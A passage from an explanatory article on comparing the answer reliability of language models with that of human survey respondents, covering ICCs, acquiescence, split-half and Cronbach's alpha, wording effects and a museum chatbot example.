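GPT-5-mini's ICCs, by contrast, are for single answers. They averaged 0.825 across the 15 questions and ranged from 0.645 to 0.947. Suchecki and Florès didn't measure human reliability, but their figures allow a rough comparison. On a scale where the total variance of human answers is 1, the model's answers had a variance of 0.098 across repeated calls. Human answers would need a reliability of about 0.90 to vary that little when the questions were repeated.

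Models can predict a person's answers consistently but inaccurately. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, asked three models ten times each to predict two vaccine attitudes of 340 Americans. They measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.97 to 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and 0.60 and 0.77 for GPT-5.4-mini on the two questions. Agreement with the people's actual answers was much lower, with a weighted kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses) of 0.14 to 0.43.

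Attempts to make simulated people more varied can also make them less reliable than real ones. Bang and colleagues tried to vary Qwen3.8-27B's answers by raising the temperature, adding life stories and telling the model to avoid stereotypes. Its reliability fell to between 33% and 59% of the level for people who answered the same questions twice, ten days apart. A simulated panel built this way would appear to change its opinions about twice as much as the real one.

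### Reverse-worded items and split halves

Some respondents tend to agree with whatever a statement says, a habit called acquiescence. Questionnaires detect it with reverse-worded items, such as "I usually resist new ideas" in a scale that measures openness to change. Let F be a respondent's average agreement with the forward items and R the average agreement with the reversed ones, both from 0 to 1. Then

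keying gap = F − R and acquiescence = (F + R)/2 − 0.5.

The gap and acquiescence figures separate opinion from answering habit, as Huang's paired questions did for models. With F = 0.8 and R = 0.6, both figures are 0.2.

In a second audit, *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared 61 models with 263 employees on the same questionnaire. Of the models, 47 generated text and 14 were decision models, which return probabilities instead, as Jev does. Every model had a smaller keying gap than people, meaning it separated forward from reversed items less sharply. The middle columns below compare each model's agreement with people's, in standard deviations of the human acquiescence score. The last column is in points on the answer scale.

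| Respondent | Forward items | Reversed items | Keying gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Median text-generating model | −1.20 | +1.40 | 1.20 |
| Solar Decide Flash | +3.41 | +3.68 | 1.05 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | −0.85 | +6.20 | 0.21 |

The gaps are small for different reasons. The median text-generating model agreed less with forward items and more with reversed ones than people did, so its answers were closer to the middle of the scale. These models typically chose an end point for 3% of answers, while people did so for 27%. Much of their smaller gap may therefore come from how rarely they chose the end points. Solar Decide Flash agreed more than people with both kinds of item, a pattern called acquiescence. Microsoft-Decision-1 seems to have misread the reversed items. Its average answer to "I usually resist new ideas" was 3.86 out of 5, compared with 1.86 for people.

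Split-half reliability needs only one sitting, so changes of mind between sittings can't affect it. A researcher divides a scale's items into two halves, scores each half, and calculates the correlation r between the two scores across respondents. Half a scale is noisier than the whole, so the estimate for the full scale is 2r/(1 + r). If r is 0.6, the estimate is 0.75. Response habits can inflate this estimate. If every item points in the same direction, acquiescence (the tendency to agree regardless of content) shifts both of a respondent's scores the same way, which raises r.

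Cronbach's alpha measures how well the items in a scale agree, and is roughly the average agreement between two halves of the scale over all possible splits. Its median was 0.88 for the text-generating models and 0.81 for people. The models' higher alpha isn't clearly a good sign, because their answers to different scales were also too strongly correlated. One general tendency typically accounted for 49% of the variance in a model's answers, compared with 28% in people's.

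### Wording, order and context

People's answers depend on how and when researchers ask. Suchecki and Florès describe an account by John Zaller and Stanley Feldman (1992), in which a person answers by averaging the considerations that come to mind at that moment. Under this account, an earlier question can change a later answer by bringing something new to mind.

A fair comparison has to measure the effect of wording in people too. The usual method is to give each wording to a random half of the sample. If "forbid" and "not allow" produce different average answers among people, a similar shift in a model is not unique to models, though it may still be a fault. But Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė cite research by Tjuatja and colleagues in which models reacted to wording changes that didn't affect human answers.

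The context should also be the same for models and people. People usually answer a whole questionnaire in one sitting and can remember their earlier answers, while most consistency tests put each question to the model in a new conversation. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, splitting the questionnaire into 12 separate calls shifted scores substantially. The average shift was 0.28 times the standard deviation of the shifts for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.26 times for Llama 4 Maverick.

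A high ICC from repeats of one prompt doesn't show that answers stay stable when the prompt changes, for example through translation. Answers to two repeats of the Lithuanian questionnaire differed by an average of 0.05 points per item, but answers to the Lithuanian and English versions differed by an average of 0.26.

### One model is one respondent

All of the reliability studies above gave the models personas. A high ICC shows that a model answers the same way each time it plays a 45-year-old manager, and differently when it plays a young clerk. It doesn't show how stable the model's answers are without a persona.

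A model without a persona is a single respondent, so there is no variance between respondents and the ICC has no meaning. Asking it 1,000 times gives 1,000 repeated measurements of that respondent, not a sample of 1,000 people. Even with personas, repeated calls to GPT-5-mini produced only 12% as much variance as remained among real people after accounting for their profiles.

A tester can avoid this problem by treating several models as the respondents. For answers that either match or don't, a counterpart of the ICC is 1 minus the ratio of disagreement within models to disagreement between models. The figures in *Worldviews in Large Language Models* give 1 − 0.13/0.22 = 0.41. The models usually repeated their answers, but they also answered similarly to one another, so a single run is weak evidence of how they differ.

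The standard error of measurement allows a direct comparison between people and a single model. It expresses human noise in points on the answer scale:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability).

If people's answers have a standard deviation of 1 point and a reliability of 0.78, the standard error of measurement is 0.47 points. The tester can compare this with the standard deviation of the model's repeated answers to the same question.

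The time between answers still differs between humans and models, since people are retested days, months or years later. Real changes of mind during that time lower the measured reliability, so Bang and colleagues treat the human figure as a lower bound. But people may also remember and repeat their earlier answers, which raises the measured reliability, so the figure could be too high or too low. Neither effect occurs across separate calls to an unchanged model.

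The closest equivalent to asking a person the same question again after a long interval is asking a new version of the model. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that two successive versions of the decision model Decider gave the same rounded answer 98% of the time.

### Matching the comparison to the claim

| Claim about the model | Suitable human comparison |
|---|---|
| It repeats its answers more reliably than people do | The same people, asked the same questions twice, with noise measured in scale points |
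| Rewording affects it more than it affects people | People who get a new wording the second time, and others who get the same wording again |
| Its opinions fit together better than people's | People's answers to the same questions in the same order, corrected for reliability |
| It can stand in for a particular person | That person's own answers on a second occasion |
| It can stand in for a population | The average answers of two human samples |
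| Its answers obey a rule of logic | None needed, since the rule is the standard |

Comparisons can give very different impressions for individuals and for populations. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared how people answered 44 questions in 2025 and 2026. The rankings of the questions by average answer correlated at 0.98. This is little evidence of how consistent individuals were, because an average stays the same if equal numbers of people switch in each direction.

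Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė describe work by Park and colleagues, who built simulations of 1,052 individual Americans and scored each one relative to how consistently the person repeated their own answers. If a person repeats 80% of their answers and the simulation matches 68% of the person's answers, it scores 0.68/0.80 = 85%.

The museum could use its guides as the human baseline. Suppose the guides and the chatbot each answer the same factual questions twice, and the guides wait two weeks between sittings. Some questions are worded the same way both times, and others are reworded. The figures show how often the first and second answers conflict.

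| Comparison | Guides | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Same respondent, same wording | 8% | 2% |
| Same respondent, new wording | 12% | 10% |
| Two different guides, new wording | 20% | – |

The chatbot contradicts itself less often than a guide does, but it is more sensitive to wording. Rewording adds 8 percentage points to its conflict rate and only 4 to a guide's. The last row matters most for visitors because two visitors will often speak to different guides but always to the same chatbot. The museum should therefore compare the chatbot's 10% with the guides' 20%.
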